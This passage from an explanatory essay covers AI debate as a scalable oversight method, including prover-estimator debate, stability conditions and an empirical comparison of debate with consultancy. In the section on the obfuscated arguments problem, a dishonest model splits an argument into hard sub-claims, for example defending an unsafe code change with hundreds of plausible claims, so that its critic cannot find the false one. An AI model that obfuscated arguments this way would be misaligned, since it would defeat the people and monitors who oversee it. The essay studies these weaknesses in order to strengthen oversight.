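4. B disputes the 7. The judge looks up the second dose, finds that it is 6 and rules against A.

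The judge has done three additions and looked up one dose. With a million doses, the debate would take about 20 splits. The debate works because a false total can't be the sum of two correct parts, so every false claim by A leads to a smaller false claim that B can attack. If the total were correct, A could answer every challenge truthfully.

In a debate, the hard claim is false only if one of the smaller claims it rests on is false, so checking a smaller claim gives some evidence about the hard one. A chain of assistance levels has no such link between cases. Reviewers at levels 4 and 5 both judge the whole program, and their agreement on one program implies nothing about another that reviewers at level 4 can't judge.

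*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic example. One AI system writes a large code change and another criticizes it. The dispute narrows from the whole change to one function, then to a call to a shared library, and finally to whether the company runs the documented version of that library. A person can check that last point quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

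A debate like this works only if the debaters can split the claim into parts that together settle it, the judge is right about the smallest parts, and the honest debater can find the false part. Irving and colleagues' original 2018 proof of what debate can achieve assumes the last condition by giving both debaters unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest one can exploit by splitting an easy question into very hard ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who credit this obfuscated arguments problem to Barnes (2020), illustrate it with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, but if the number is the product of two huge primes, nobody knows a practical way to find those factors.

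Suppose A claims that such a number is prime. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that no range contains a factor. B knows from the quick test that this is false, but can't find a factor of a number hundreds of digits long, so B has to guess which range to dispute. If B guesses wrong, A wins. With 8,051, B could find the factors 83 and 97 and dispute the right range.

The problem also occurs outside mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that it arose naturally in Barnes's experiments. In a code review, a model could defend an unsafe change with hundreds of plausible claims about individual functions. The critic might be sure from the program's behavior that something is wrong but unable to say which claim is false.

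An earlier solution by Brown-Cohen and others requires the first debater to write out the complete argument in a form people can judge. An honest debater can then win with limited computing power. But this gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the debaters need to work through only a small part of the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

The newer protocol removes the need to find the flaw. One debater, Alice (the prover), splits her claim into smaller ones. The other, Bob (the estimator), states how likely these are to be true, alone and in combination. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right, and loses if she is wrong.

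In the example of the prime number, suppose Bob knows that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. He gives each of Alice's ten smaller claims a 90% chance of being true, but gives no chance to all ten being true together, so he also rejects her main claim. Alice can pick a range and bet that 90% is too low. If that range contains no factor, she gains 0.1, and otherwise she loses 0.9. Since she doesn't know where the factor is either, her average gain is

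0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Bob has rejected a false argument without knowing which part is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this in general, with limited extra computing power, by finding probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth. The computing power he needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice should split her argument into only a few parts at a time.

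An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every smaller claim that might come up and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. More precisely, if each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of changing, where ρ is a fixed number.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, so ρ is 4. When a program is safe only if all ten of its functions are safe, ρ is 10, because ten 1% risks can add up to 10%. Risks add up in the same way across a chain of assistance levels.

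If no stable argument exists, Bob can defeat a true claim as well as a false one, so his win doesn't show that the claim is false. Fragile or long arguments also make training harder. The guaranteed reward for an honest Alice is 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this is only 1/4,096. Bob's probabilities must be precise enough for such a small difference to matter, and the computation he needs grows with the square of that precision.

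A July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability in terms of the wrong kind of probability. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake.

### Human judges in a debate

The theorem treats the human answer to the smallest claims as the truth. If most reviewers wrongly believe that a library rounds doses up, a debate that ends with that question will reach the wrong result, and both debaters can learn to expect it. A judge who has to check every split also has many chances to make a mistake. With 20 splits and a 2% risk of error at each, the judge has a 67% chance of getting them all right.

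Splitting the claim is easier for sums than for most things people judge. Ten functions may each be safe but unsafe in combination, so the debaters must also make claims about how the functions interact. There may be no agreed way to decide whether a risk is acceptable by answering smaller questions. Factual claims about software are better suited to splitting, although a single fault can make a program unsafe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice should supply enough tests to make the conclusion likely even if Bob doubts any one of them.

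*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges to compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. When the researchers assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer at random, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every kind of task. Debate also beat judges working alone when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. The results were mixed on tasks where the judges had the same information as the debaters, including mathematics and coding. A reviewer who can read all the code is closer to the judges in these tasks.

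A company could still use the idea to test some of the 420 verdicts that its reviewers are confident about only when they have AI help. For each verdict, the helper would have to trace its conclusion back to small factual claims, such as which version of a library is running. A second model would choose which claims to dispute, and reviewers without AI help would settle them. If the helper can't connect a verdict to claims that unaided reviewers can settle, the company should treat that verdict as untested, even if the helper has done well on easier code.
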